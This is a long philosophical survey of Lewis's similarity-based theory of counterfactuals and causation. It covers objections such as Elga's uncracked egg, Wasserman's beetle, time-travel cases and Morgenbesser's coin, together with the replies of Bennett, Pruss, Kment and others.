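Bennett agreed that the weights solve the Nixon problem, but doubted that a theory needs them all. If the nearest worlds could not contain any miracles, the signal could not die in the wire, and pressing the button would lead to the holocaust. The cover-up world is a problem only because Lewis ranks perfect match above avoiding small miracles, and he then needs the distinction between big and small miracles to exclude it. Bennett proposed merging the first criterion with the third and the second with the fourth. Worlds without miracles would then come first, ordered by how much they are like ours.

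The drawback is that, under determinism, if anything about the present were different, the whole past would have been different too. In 1984 Bennett did not mind this, because he wanted a theory that also covered statements about how the past would have been different. He later criticized the theory, as Kment (2006) notes in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*. The drawback is more serious for anyone who wants to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. If there would have been no throw had the window not broken, then the throw depends on the break, and the problem of effects returns.

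A separate difficulty is how to combine several kinds of similarity into one ordering. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, compare this to combining the preferences of several voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no voting rule can meet four conditions that each seem reasonable. Applied to worlds, the conditions are:

- If one world is more similar than another in every respect, it is more similar overall.
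- How two worlds compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect.
- The method works for any combination of rankings in the separate respects.
- No single respect settles every comparison in which it favours one world over the other.

A strict ranking like Lewis's breaks the last condition, because avoiding big miracles takes priority over everything else. This may be acceptable if there is a good reason for the priority. But a theorist then can't just say that the ordering "balances" all the respects of similarity, as though there were an obvious way to do it. Kroedel and Huber's solution is to measure similarity in each respect by numerical degrees instead of only ranking worlds.

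### Working back from accepted counterfactuals

Few people would come up with Lewis's weights if asked what makes two worlds alike. Lewis conceded this, and cited an opinion survey of Bennett's as evidence that people's explicit judgements do not give perfect match such importance. He started with counterfactuals that we already know to be true or false, and looked for a similarity relation that gives the right results when combined with the truth rule. He thought it would be a mistake to settle our opinions about similarity first and then use them to test the rule, because that would test the rule only in combination with a "foolish denial of the shiftiness of similarity."

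He had an argument that the relation behind counterfactuals must differ from offhand similarity, which he credited to Pavel Tichý and Richard J. Hall. Sometimes two statements like these both seem true:

- If Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different.
- If Nixon had pressed the button and the signal had failed, the world would not be very different.

If both statements are true, they involve two similarity relations, an offhand one for "very different" and another for "if". Lewis did not find it surprising that one sentence could involve both. Suppose there were only one relation. By the first statement, the nearest worlds where Nixon presses the button are very different from ours. By the second, some worlds where he presses it and the signal fails are not very different from ours. These would then be nearer than the nearest worlds where he presses the button, which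 is impossible.

Not every resemblance has to count. Lewis's example is that the ratio of vowels to consonants is irrelevant when comparing the works of the philosophers Wittgenstein and Heidegger. G. Lee Bowie objected that if some differences count for nothing, there could be a world that differs from ours only in those respects. That world would be as close to ours as ours is to itself, which Lewis's second condition on the ordering rules out. Lewis replied that there may be no such world. If two philosophers' writings were alike in every respect that mattered, they would be the same word for word, so their ratios of vowels to consonants would also be the same.

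Bennett came to accept that he had misunderstood Lewis's 1973 book. According to Bennett, Lewis had appealed to everyday similarity only in order to reject the view that the respects of similarity are too many and too hard to compare for any overall judgement to be useful, and had not promised that people's first impressions would give the right ordering.

### Does the ordering predict anything?

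This method is open to the objection that Lewis chose the weights to get the answers he wanted. If he picked an ordering because it makes the counterfactual about Nixon true, he can't use the truth of that counterfactual as evidence for his theory.

Hájek makes a related criticism of philosophers who leave the ordering unspecified. Such a theory doesn't predict whether any particular counterfactual is true, so our judgements about counterfactuals can't support it, and it can't help with hard cases. One could reply that a theory of meaning doesn't have to make such predictions. On the standard account of "and", "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, but this doesn't settle which sentences of that form are true. Hájek answers that we already understand what it is for A to be true and for B to be true, whereas we have no independent understanding of an unspecified ordering.

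Even without the weights, the truth rule determines which inferences are valid. But, as Hájek points out, this depends only on having an ordering of worlds, whether or not that ordering is based on similarity. An ordering that put the worlds *least* like ours first would also block the inference from Hoover's being born a Russian to his being a traitor.

The charge is less convincing against the weights themselves. Bennett considered whether they amounted to "drastic ad hoc gerrymandering" and thought that Lewis had an answer. Lewis counted big miracles as greater departures from similarity than small ones, which even offhand judgement supports, and then argued that in a world like ours it takes a big miracle to return to actual history. He therefore did not have to stipulate that miracles leading away from actual history count for less than miracles leading back to it. Whether he was right,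 and so whether the weights give counterfactuals a direction in time, depends on how events leave traces. Bennett also thought it a substantive hypothesis that some relation reasonably called overall similarity gives the right results.

Lewis derived the weights from one example and can apply them unchanged to others. They give the right answers about the window and the barometer, but their predictions look wrong in other cases.

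One of these cases comes from Hájek, who did not click his fingers at any time last year. On Lewis's criteria, if he had clicked them at some time during the year, he would have done so at the very last moment, midnight on New Year's Eve, because a later click lets the world match ours perfectly for longer and no other criterion favours an earlier one. The same goes for everyone else who did not click their fingers, and if they had all done so, they would have clicked in unison at midnight. Hájek adds that Lewis's argument about Nixon only supports the claim that "a lot of" perfect match is worth a small miracle, while Lewis's second criterion requires as much perfect match as possible.

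This objection is stronger against the weights as a theory of counterfactuals than as part of a theory of causation. Hájek's supposition leaves the time open, whereas when we ask what a particular throw caused, we suppose that it did not happen at its actual time. Even then, maximizing perfect match with our world favours worlds that depart from it at the last possible moment, and Lewis wanted a gradual transition. If a match is a foot away from the striking surface, he said, we should not suppose that it could have been struck without first travelling that foot.

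Ryan Wasserman challenges the central idea in Lewis's reply to Fine. *The future similarity objection revisited* (Wasserman 2006) re-examines that reply, and *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* (Schaffer 2004) describes a counterexample of Wasserman's. A beetle is in a sealed box with a button wired to the bomb. The wire is the only way for anything in the box to affect the world outside. The beetle never touches the button, and shortly afterwards something erases the box and everything in it. It still seems true that if the beetle had bumped the button, there would have been a holocaust.

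Lewis's weights give the opposite answer, that the bump would have been harmless. In one possible world, the beetle bumps the button and a small miracle stops the signal before it leaves the box. All traces of the bump are inside the box and soon disappear along with it. From then on, this world matches ours perfectly without a big miracle, so it counts as more similar to ours than any world where the bombs fall.

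If the story is changed so that the beetle does bump the button and the bombs fall, the weights also give the wrong answer about causation. In the nearest world without the bump, a small miracle at the wall of the box sends a signal down the wire, and everything outside happens exactly as it did. The holocaust therefore does not depend on the bump. Lewis's causal chains do not help, because the same reasoning applies to every event inside the box, so no chain connects the bump to anything outside. The theory thus implies that the bump was not a cause of the holocaust, although it set off the bombs.

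Schaffer expects that Lewis would have dismissed the example as far-fetched. Lewis held that we ordinarily assume events leave traces everywhere, and that our judgements about cases which violate such assumptions are unreliable. Schaffer doubts that we ordinarily assume anything so sophisticated, and finds the beetle example easy enough to understand. He seems right, because we can follow the wire from the button to the bomb without having any opinion about what happens to the box later. Schaffer proposes counting a match between worlds only where it is causally independent of the supposition, which may make the theory circular.

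### The default reading

Even if the weights are right for some uses of counterfactuals, they cannot be right for all of them. Lewis borrowed an example from P. B. Downing in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Both lines of reasoning sound acceptable, although they lead to opposite conclusions.

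According to Lewis, the two lines of reasoning use different similarity orderings. Usually we keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcomes his pride. When someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to an ordering on which the speaker could be right, then later switch back. The wording often changes too: "there would *have to have been* no quarrel" sounds more natural than "there would have been no quarrel".

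Kment discusses a similar example from Frank Jackson, about a man on the tenth floor with no safety net below his window. If he jumped, he would be badly hurt. He protests that he is sensible and would only jump if he had put a net there first. We may accept this once he has said it, but people who hear about the case without such preparation will say he would be hurt. Kment agrees with Lewis that the second reading is the default, which holds unless something in the conversation overrides it.

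Lewis's weights describe the default reading, and he specified that causal dependence requires that reading. On the backtracking reading, if Jim had asked for help today, yesterday's quarrel would not have happened. If his not asking counts as an event, the quarrel depends on it, so his silence today is a cause of the quarrel yesterday. In 1973 Lewis had said only that some acceptable ways of making similarity precise give the right direction of dependence, and that an account of causation should use those. By 1979 he had some evidence, from how people talk, that one reading is standard, and this evidence was independent of his account of causation.

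The default reading may leave some counterfactuals without a definite truth value. Suppose Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War. One can say that he would have used the atom bomb, because he was ruthless and it was available, or that he would have used catapults, because those were the weapons he knew. Lewis thought either statement could be right in a suitable context, though not both together. Kment doubts that the default reading makes either one definitely true or false. If so, some causal claims will also lack a definite truth value, as Lewis had already accepted.

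### Measuring shared history

In *A Logic of Stability*, Esteves (2025) proposes a much simpler ordering, in which worlds are more similar the longer they share a history. Each world is a sequence of ones and zeros. The first digit records whether a certain event happened, the second whether a later event happened, and so on. If two worlds first differ at the nth digit, the distance between them is 1/2ⁿ. A world's distance from itself is zero.

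Suppose that there are just three events: a quarrel, a throw and the breaking of a window. All three happen in the actual world, so it is 111. The distances from it are:

| Worlds | First difference | Distance from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | the break | 1/2³ = 1/8 |
| 101 and 100 | the throw | 1/2² = 1/4 |
| 011, 010, 001 and 000 | the quarrel | 1/2 |

The nearest worlds without the throw are 101, where the window breaks anyway, and 100, where it does not. They are equally close, so by Lewis's rule it is false that the window would not have broken without the throw, and the break does not depend on the throw. Nixon's button raises the same problem. The world where the signal fails and the world where it does not both depart from ours before he presses the button, so they are equally close to ours.

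Esteves's metric captures only part of Lewis's second weight. It measures how long two worlds match perfectly from the beginning, whereas Lewis also counts perfect match that comes later. The world 011 differs from the actual world in only one event, but in this metric it is as far away as 000. The metric also leaves out laws, so it omits Lewis's first and third weights. A window that breaks for no reason does not make a world any more distant. The metric omits the fourth weight, approximate match, as well.

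Excluding worlds that violate the actual laws after they diverge from ours would restore the dependence, since it would leave 100 as the only nearest world without the throw. But it would not help with Hájek's finger click, where the metric implies that if at least one of the three events had not happened, the one missing would have been the last.

Esteves mainly uses the metric to define how stable a truth is, meaning how far one can move from a world before it stops being true. In the example, the quarrel occurs in every world within 1/4 of the actual one, but the throw only in those within 1/8, so the quarrel is the more stable fact. Esteves then gives a set of axioms for reasoning about stability and proves that they are sound and complete for ultrametric spaces. These are spaces where the distance between two points is never greater than the larger of their distances from any third point:

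d(x, y) ≤ max{d(x, z), d(y, z)}

Shared history is one of several ways to get distances of this kind, and no formula in Esteves's logic distinguishes between these ways.

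## Whether similarity explains why causes come first

Lewis's four weights refer to laws, miracles and regions of perfect match, but not to earlier or later times. He still wanted them to imply that the future depends on the present while the past, apart from a short run-up to the supposed event, does not. He could have written this asymmetry into the similarity ordering, but then the ordering would not have explained why we think of the future as open and the past as closed. So the asymmetry had to come from some fact about the actual world.

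Lewis appealed to the fact that events leave a great many traces. In his terminology, a determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions at some other time that guarantees the fact, given the laws. Under determinism, every fact has at least one determinant at every earlier and later time. Lewis thought that in our world most facts have few earlier determinants and very many later ones. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, was a wave spreading out from a point. He claimed that countless tiny samples of the wave each determine what happened at the source. The laws also allow waves that contract onto a point from all sides, but these never occur.

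A miracle has to break the link between a fact and whatever guarantees it. Making Nixon press the button takes a small miracle that cuts a few neurons off from their usual causes, but returning to our future afterwards takes a large one, because every trace he leaves has to be removed. Lewis called this difference the asymmetry of miracles. He did not think it held in every possible world, since in a world containing a single atom, returning to actual history would be no harder than leaving it.

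Bennett pointed out that a small miracle can make even complicated worlds converge. In one world, Nixon's neurons misfire and the bombs fall. Under determinism, another world matches this one from the misfiring onwards but contains no miracle, and so has a different past. The misfiring is therefore a small miracle that makes the bombed world converge exactly on the other world. This did not refute Lewis, who only needed convergence on *our* history to be difficult, and Bennett had no argument that it could be easy.

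### The egg that was never cracked

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga (2001) challenges Lewis's theory with an example. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis's theory ought to imply that without the cracking there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05, but not that Gretta would not have taken the egg out of her refrigerator at 7:55. Elga assumes Newtonian mechanics for simplicity and constructs a possible world that poses a problem for both verdicts.

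1. Take the state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. Events now run backwards without breaking any law. The egg gives its heat back to the pan, while vibrations in the metal and sound waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it.
2. This requires extraordinary coordination. Many microscopic arrangements of particles would look like the same cooked egg, but only a minute proportion of them lead to anything so strange. They lie in scattered specks and thin strands among arrangements where the egg just sits and cools.
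3. Move a few molecules in the pan. They knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads into the air, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays where it is.
4. Reverse all the velocities again. The resulting state differs from the actual state at 8:05 only in those few molecules, but in its lawful past nobody cracked the egg.
5. Now consider a world with that past, in which a small miracle at 8:05 puts the molecules in their actual positions. From then on it matches our world perfectly.

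In this world, the egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and became fresher over time. Shortly before 8:05 it warmed up until it looked newly cooked. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but she never did. These false traces came about lawfully, though very improbably, and are already there when the miracle occurs. According to Elga, Lewis mistakenly assumed that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of it until the miracle, which would then have to produce them all.

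The third step rests on the empirical claim that changing just a few molecules is enough, which Elga makes plausible but does not prove. Whether the claim is true depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Elga thinks it also holds for many ordinary processes, including milk mixing into coffee, balloons popping and glass shattering.

Two worlds without the cracking now compete to be nearest.

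| | Early miracle | Late miracle |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the laws | a few of Gretta's neurons, just before 8:00 | a few molecules in the pan, at 8:05 |
| Perfect match with our world | before the miracle | after the miracle |
| Gretta takes the egg out at 7:55 | yes | no |
| Cooked egg in the pan at 8:05 | no | yes |

Neither world contains a large miracle, so which is closer depends on Lewis's second weight. If they are equally close, the cooked egg does not depend on the cracking. If the late-miracle world is closer, Gretta's taking the egg out of the refrigerator depends on her cracking it five minutes later, so by Lewis's definition the cracking would be a cause of something that had already happened.

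In *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, Pruss (2003) gives a reason to expect the worse result. The universe's future is probably longer than its past, and may be infinite, so a world that shares our future matches ours over a larger region than one that shares our past. Pruss also thinks it is absurd for the length of the universe's future to affect whether everyday counterfactuals are true.

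If Elga is right about shattering glass, Lewis's problem of effects also returns for the rock and the window. If we shift a few molecules in the shards and run the laws backwards, the pane never reassembles or sends the rock back to the thrower's hand. If a world with that past is the nearest one without the break, then without the break there would have been no throw, so the break counts as a cause of the throw.

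Pruss argues that even in Lewis's favourite example, real traces do not guarantee what they are traces of. Suppose a source releases a certain amount of energy as a spherical wave, and we replace one sample of the wave with a weaker one. The total energy is now smaller, so the source cannot have released the original amount, even though the other samples are unchanged. Those samples therefore did not guarantee the release of that amount. This leaves open whether they guarantee that there was a release of some kind, and Elga's argument goes further on this point.

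Tomkow and Vihvelin argue in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals* that such guarantees would also make Lewis's own account of Nixon contradictory. In the actual world, earlier conditions guarantee that Nixon does not press the button. On Lewis's account, those conditions have many determinants at the moment when he would have pressed it. A small miracle in his brain leaves most of these determinants in place, and they guarantee the earlier conditions, which in turn guarantee that he does not press the button. The laws therefore forbid a state in which these determinants remain and he presses it, even though Lewis needs the world to obey the laws from then on. Ordinary traces, which are evidence of the past but do not guarantee it, avoid this contradiction, but they give no reason to think that returning to actual history takes a large miracle.

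### Choosing what to suppose

Pruss thinks Elga's counterexample is correct but offers Lewis a way to answer it. "Gretta doesn't crack the egg" could be true because she has no hands, because there is no pan, or because the egg is already cracked. Someone who says it presumably means that she leaves an intact egg alone, so worlds with ancient slime in the pan are irrelevant.

This reply is more useful for conversation than for causation. Lewis's definition of dependence always involves supposing that some event did not occur, without saying what happened instead. Pruss notes that if only positive suppositions are allowed, we can no longer ask simply whether cracking the egg caused the cooked egg. We can ask whether cracking the egg, rather than putting it back in the refrigerator, caused the cooked egg, and somebody has to choose that alternative.

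Pruss also gives an example with a positive supposition. A steel ball hangs from a cable one metre above a rubber pad. Several torches cut the cable at once, and the ball falls and bounces back to 0.9 metres. Suppose that, shortly after the cut, the ball had been at rest at 0.8 metres and had been no higher for the previous two seconds. A small miracle beforehand would have difficulty bringing this about, since the ball was hanging higher and nothing was available to cut the cable earlier.

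A world where the ball was at 0.8 metres needs only a small miracle afterwards to share our future. If events are run backwards from the moment when the ball has squashed the pad, the pad supplies 90% of the energy needed to lift the ball one metre, and heat and vibrations in the floor supply the other 10%. Removing 22% of the pad's energy reduces its share to about 70% of what is needed, so with the other 10% the ball rises to 0.8 metres. In the normal direction of time, this is a world that shares our future after a small miracle in the pad. By Lewis's weights it is closer than its rivals, so if the ball had been at 0.8 metres, the past would have been different in many specific ways.

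Pruss explains why Lewis's weights so often give the right answers by saying that people are selective about what they suppose. They rarely ask what would have happened if something had been true unless they can imagine how it might have come about, and they look for that process in the past. When asked what Queen Victoria would be doing if she were alive today, we first want to know whether to suppose that she never died or that she revived in her grave. In Nixon's case, the obvious process is that he makes a different decision.

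Pruss argues that most things that never happened would take a large miracle to bring about, whenever the miracle occurred. A small earlier miracle could bring about a minority of them, and only a few of these could also come about through a small later miracle. If people mostly consider suppositions that a small earlier miracle could bring about, Lewis's weights will mostly favour worlds that share our past. But one could equally select suppositions that a small later miracle could bring about, and the weights would then favour worlds that share our future. The asymmetry comes from the choice of suppositions, and people make that choice because they already believe that causes come first.

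The argument about proportions is informal, and Pruss offers it only as plausible. Another of his examples is harder for a theory of causation to dismiss, because it removes actual events. Nixon presses the button, and a thousand devices hidden along the cable cut it before the signal gets through. If none of the devices had gone off, there would surely have been a holocaust. Lewis's weights imply that there would not have been. Stopping a thousand reliable devices takes a large miracle, whereas changing Nixon's mind takes only a small one in a single neuron, so in the nearest worlds where no device goes off, Nixon never presses the button. His pressing it then depends on what the devices did later. Lewis could reply that "at least one device goes off" does not describe a genuine event and so cannot be a cause. That would avoid the backward causation, but the counterfactual about the holocaust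 would still be false on his theory.

### Putting the direction in by hand

The simplest repair is one that Lewis had already considered. His Analysis 1 applies to a supposition A about a particular time. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if and only if C holds in every possible world that meets these conditions:

1. A is true.
2. Everything matches actual history until a transition period that begins shortly before the time of A.
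3. The actual laws hold at all times after the time of A.
4. During the transition and the time of A, the world differs from ours no more than A requires.

Elga's late-miracle world fails the second condition, so how closely its future matches ours no longer matters. But Lewis thought Analysis 1 gave roughly the right results without explaining them, because it stipulates that the past stays the same. Anyone who uses it to analyze causation has to take the direction of time as given and, at least if they use its simple form, rule out backward causation.

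The length of the transition is also a problem. If John F. Kennedy had run for a second term in 1964, history could not have matched ours until shortly before the campaign, because in our history he was already dead by then. Tomkow and Vihvelin ask how far back the transition must go. If it must go back far enough to remove every fact that would have been different had he run, the analysis is circular, because it uses counterfactuals to say when counterfactuals are true.

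The past also depends on the present during the transition. In Bennett's example, if Adlai Stevenson had been president in February 1953, he would have won the election of November 1952. Lewis hoped that such dependence would be too indefinite to count as causation. Bennett grants that Lewis can probably avoid backward causation between events here, since Stevenson's failure to become president is not obviously an event. But Bennett believes that every fact about the past is closed, and Lewis's theory does not support that belief.

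Another approach holds fixed only one feature of the past, its low entropy. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and physicists explain its increase by the very low entropy of the early universe. On Douglas Kutach's theory, as Pruss describes it, one can assert "if A had occurred, B would have occurred" when B is highly probable given A and a low-entropy beginning. This handles Elga's egg example because the late-miracle world did not begin in a low-entropy state. In that world, slime turns into fresh food as time passes, and the region in which disorder is decreasing is larger the further back one looks.

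Kutach recognizes that his theory does not ground the asymmetry. It requires a special beginning but no special end, so it already treats the two directions of time differently. Unlike Analysis 1, it at least starts from a feature of the universe that physics independently supports. But it has trouble with suppositions about the beginning itself. If the universe had started with high entropy, it would presumably have high entropy now, but under the theory we would have to calculate the probability of this given a start with both high and low entropy.

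### Worlds without miracles

Bennett's 1984 theory avoids the problem of late miracles by allowing no miracles at all. It evaluates a supposition about a time T by considering only worlds that obey our laws throughout and choosing those closest to ours at T, ignoring all other times. The laws then determine what happens before and after T.

Bennett's theory treats both directions of time alike, and he admitted that he could not explain why the past seems closed. Pruss uses Elga's method to argue against the theory. Suppose an egg falls and smashes on the floor, and afterwards the largest piece of shell had been a quarter of an inch to one side. The lawful world most like ours at that moment has every other fragment in its actual place. If you trace that world back in time, the pieces fail to reassemble. So on Bennett's theory, if that piece had been a quarter of an inch away, it would not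 have come from an egg. In a note added to his paper in 2011, Bennett called his theory "certainly false", though he stood by most of the rest of the paper.

Tomkow and Vihvelin defend the theory and think it can explain the asymmetry after all. They accuse Lewis of confusing two claims. The first is that if the present were different, the past would be just as it was. The second is that the past would be different, but in no particular way. They accept only the second. If the window were not broken now, Suzy might not have thrown anything, she might have missed, or a bird might have got in the way. Each of these histories would leave its own traces in the present, and none would make the present clearly more like ours than the others would.

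A version of one of their models shows how this works. Someone sets two switches, A and B. Later a lamp is lit if exactly one switch is on, and two records show how the switches were set. These are the laws, and three of the lawful worlds are:

| World | Switch A | Switch B | Lamp | Record of A | Record of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | on | off | lit | on | off |
| Second | off | off | dark | off | off |
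| Third | on | on | dark | on | on |

If A had been off, the lamp would have been dark. This supposition concerns the earlier time, when the second world is the most like ours of those where A is off, because B is still off in it. But it is not true that if the lamp had been dark, A would have been off. This supposition concerns the later time, when the second and third worlds are equally similar to ours because each differs in the lamp and one record. The lamp therefore depends on A, but A does not depend on the lamp.

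The records are a harder case because, by law, the record of A shows "on" exactly when A is on, so each depends on the other. Tomkow and Vihvelin respond that causation requires dependence that the laws alone do not guarantee. This rules out the record as a cause of the switch setting, but in the model it also rules out the switch setting as a cause of the record. Real records depend on many other conditions, so such perfect connections may be rare.

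Two larger problems remain. First, if determinism is true and there are no miracles, the whole past would have to be different for anything in the present to be different. Tomkow and Vihvelin accept this. Second, like Bennett, they compare worlds only at the time of the supposition, so Pruss's eggshell seems to be as much of a problem for them as for him.

### Time travel

Lewis refused to stipulate that causes come before their effects, partly because he thought time travel was possible, a view he defended in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). For someone to arrive in the past as the same person who left, the departure must help to cause the earlier arrival. Lewis said that he had taken care not to rule out this kind of backward causation.

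Dowe (2021), in *Does Lewis' Theory of Causation Permit Time Travel?*, argues that Lewis accidentally ruled out most time travel. In Dowe's example, someone is asleep when a comet passes. An older version of the same person then arrives with instructions for a time machine. The person follows them, presses the button, travels back, sees the comet, and gives the instructions to their younger self. Pressing the button should be a cause of seeing the comet.

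In one world where the traveller does not press the button, no visitor appears and the traveller never sees the comet. In another, the traveller's wife receives instructions from her own older self and presses the button, and the couple travel back and see the comet together. Both worlds match ours until just before the travellers' arrival, and neither needs a miracle. Determinism ordinarily rules out two lawful histories with the same past, but here events also depend on what comes out of the time machine, which the past before its arrival does not determine. Physicists have found that some models of wormholes also allow more than one lawful history from the same past.

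For the comet sighting to depend on the button, worlds like the one with the wife would have to be less similar to the actual world than worlds without the sighting. Keeping more of actual history does not achieve this. If the visitor still delivers the instructions and a small miracle stops the traveller's finger, nobody arrives to see the comet, and a large miracle must erase every difference this makes before the instructions change hands. Lewis's first weight excludes such a world. The appeal to traces, which was supposed to keep causation running forwards, therefore also rules out backward causation in cases where it should occur.

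A defender of Lewis might object that seeing the comet after the wife's journey would be a different event. This objection is harder to make against a related example from Dowe, in which another visitor persuades the traveller to return to the machine and presses the button instead. Appealing to causal chains does not help either, because the first link would have to depend on pressing the button, and the same argument applies to whatever link one chooses.

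Collins and colleagues, and also Wasserman, had reached the same conclusion with different arguments, which Dowe rejects. In the example from Collins and colleagues, a billiard ball comes out of a time portal and knocks its younger self into the entrance. If the ball had vanished just before going in, a second small miracle could have put it back at the exit, and nearly everything would match our world. Wasserman's example uses an electron, which a small miracle could also replace. Dowe replies that the examples work only because the objects are simple. A real ball reflects light and makes a noise as it rolls, and replacing the light and sound too would take a large miracle. He adds that in a world of just two colliding particles, Lewis's weights imply that there is no causation even forward in time, because there are too few traces to make returning to actual history difficult.

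In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel*, Vihvelin (2023) also concludes that a basic feature of Lewis's theory of counterfactuals is incompatible with time travel, crediting the argument to Michael Tooley and noting that Wasserman had recently endorsed it. Dowe allows that backward causation is possible on Lewis's theory if the region containing an event's earlier effects does not overlap with the region containing its causes, and nothing in the first region affects the second. Lewis's own story, in which Tim goes back to kill his grandfather, does not meet this condition, because the grandfather's survival is among the causes of Tim's journey.

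## Chance, coins and the charge of circularity

Lewis designed his 1973 definition of causation and his 1979 similarity weights for deterministic worlds, although he believed that our world is not deterministic. If some events happen by chance, a similarity theorist has to decide which chance outcomes would have been the same if something else had been different. Many philosophers think that the answer depends on what causes what. If they are right, using similarity to define causation is circular.

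### Morgenbesser's coin

The standard example comes from the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, and Michael Slote reported it in 1978. Someone offers you a bet that a coin will land heads, and you decline. The toss is indeterministic, so the laws of nature and the whole state of the world beforehand don't determine how the coin will land. It lands heads, and it seems true that if you had accepted the bet, you would have won.

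You would have won only if the coin had still landed heads, and Lewis's first three weights do not guarantee that. Suppose a small miracle makes you accept. Your acceptance leaves traces, so the world matches ours only approximately from then on. The coin can land either way without a further miracle. Some of the nearest worlds therefore have heads and others tails, so it is false that you would have won.

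If approximate match has some weight, it counts in favour of a world where the coin lands heads, as it does in ours, but Schaffer points out that other resemblances can cancel this one. Suppose a gambler called Lucky bets on heads, the coin lands tails, and Lucky loses. If Lucky had bet on tails, the coin landing tails would have preserved the result of the toss, but its landing heads would have preserved Lucky's loss. Either result could have had the wider consequences, so approximate match may favour the wrong world.

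An example from Pavel Tichý suggests that approximate match should have no weight. A man always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears it or leaves it at home at random. Today the weather is bad, so he is wearing his hat. If the weather had been fine, he might have been wearing it, but we can't say that he would have been. If approximate match had even a little weight, the fine-weather worlds where he wears the hat would be nearer, and we would have to say that he would have been wearing it. Lewis knew of both examples and wrote in 1979, "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why."

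### The same ticket from another machine

Kment gives two examples in which perfect match causes the same trouble. A sealed box contains three random devices. When someone presses a button outside, a signal goes to the first device, which passes it at random to one of the other two. That device then picks the winning lottery ticket, and a display outside the box shows the number. Each of the two gives every ticket the same chance. Nothing else inside the box ever affects anything outside it. On this occasion the first device passes the signal to device B, and ticket 17 wins.

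Suppose the signal had gone to device C instead. We have no reason to think ticket 17 would still have won, since C would have made a fresh draw. But Lewis's weights imply that it would have, because if C also picks 17 and sends the result at the same moment, everything outside the box matches our world perfectly from then on, and this match requires no miracle.

Now suppose you were watching the draw on television hundreds of miles away and had just turned down an offer to buy ticket 17. If you had bought it, you would have won. Here we do keep the result of the draw the same. Almost everyone Kment asked rejected the claim about device C, and most accepted the claim about the ticket.

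| What we suppose | What actually happened | Would it still have happened? | Does the supposition change how it came about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You accept the bet | The coin landed heads | yes | no |
| You buy ticket 17 | Ticket 17 won | yes | no |
| The signal goes to device C | Ticket 17 won | perhaps not | yes |
| The weather is fine | The man wore his hat | perhaps not | yes |

Kment concludes that a particular fact shared by two worlds makes them closer if and only if it has the same causal history in both. When a supposition concerns one particular event in a world with chance, the nearest worlds by this principle roughly meet the conditions of Lewis's Analysis 1: the supposition is true, history matches ours until shortly before the event, and our laws hold afterwards. Kment's principle adds a fourth condition, that later chance events turn out as they actually did if they have the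 same causes as in our world.

Kment then extends the principle from causes to explanations in general, because of examples about laws. Nobody Kment asked thought that, if the law of gravitation had not been a law, bodies would still have moved at least roughly as it describes. But Lewis's first weight implies that they would have, because widespread exceptions would amount to a big miracle. Kment explains the intuition by saying that bodies obey the law because it is a law. If they moved in the same way in a world where it was not a law, they would do so for some other reason or for none, and the resemblance would not count. This assumes that laws explain what happens, which some philosophers deny. Lewis took laws to be the theorems of the best overall system for describing the world, so he might have rejected this example, but he would still have had to answer the one about the lottery.

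### The argument in steps

The circularity argument combines these judgements:

1. If you had accepted the bet, you would have won.
2. By Lewis's truth rule, the coin must therefore land heads in all the nearest worlds where you accept, so the result of the toss counts towards similarity.
3. If the signal had gone to device C, ticket 17 might not have won, so in that case the result of the draw does not count.
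4. The relevant difference is causal. Your decision has no effect on the toss, whereas sending the signal to C replaces some of the causes of the result.
5. Which worlds are nearest therefore depends partly on what causes what.
6. Lewis defines causation by what happens in the nearest worlds, so his definition presupposes causation.

The argument concerns whether Lewis's theory can explain causation in terms of something else, which was the original reason for turning to counterfactuals. It does not imply that the theory gives wrong answers about causes.

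### Would you really have won?

Loewenstein questions the first premise in *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021). In Loewenstein's version, a machine fires a photon at two slits, and the coin lands heads if the photon goes through the left one. We could reason that the bet doesn't affect the photon, so the photon would have gone through the same slit. Or we could imagine going back to just before the bet, changing the decision, and letting events unfold again. The photon would then have an even chance of going through either slit, so you might have lost.

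Arif Ahmed defends the usual judgement with an argument whose first premise is that if one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have happened without the first. Loewenstein accepts this under determinism but not for chance events. The premise may seem obvious only because we rarely notice chance in everyday life. If a basketball shot has a 99.9% chance of going in, changing something irrelevant leaves it almost certain to go in, so we get used to treating the outcome as fixed. *Tossing Morgenbesser’s Coin* (Goodsell 2022) also argues against inferring that an event would still have happened from the lack of a causal connection.

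Schaffer is unwilling to give up the judgement and agrees with the philosopher Dorothy Edgington that doing so would be "wishful thinking". He compares changing the bet with swatting the coin in mid-air. Most of us think that Lucky would have won by changing the bet but only might have won by swatting the coin. This contrast is good evidence that we consider causes when we make such judgements. It does not settle whether the judgements are correct, because the habit Loewenstein describes would produce the same contrast.

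Even if Loewenstein is right about the bet, Lewis's weights still give the wrong answer about device C. Ignoring all match after the supposed event would avoid this, but it would also build the direction of time into the ordering, something Lewis rejected when he considered Analysis 1.

Schwarz instead objects, in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* (2009), that the coin cannot be a counterexample to the 1979 weights because Lewis restricted them to deterministic worlds. If we ignore the restriction and suppose that chance is everywhere, the weights make it true that you would have won, because in the nearest worlds you accept the bet by chance and further chance events restore a perfect match with our future, including the coin's landing heads. Schwarz thinks that Lewis was mistaken to treat the coin as relevant, and that without it Lewis had no good reason to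 give approximate match any weight.

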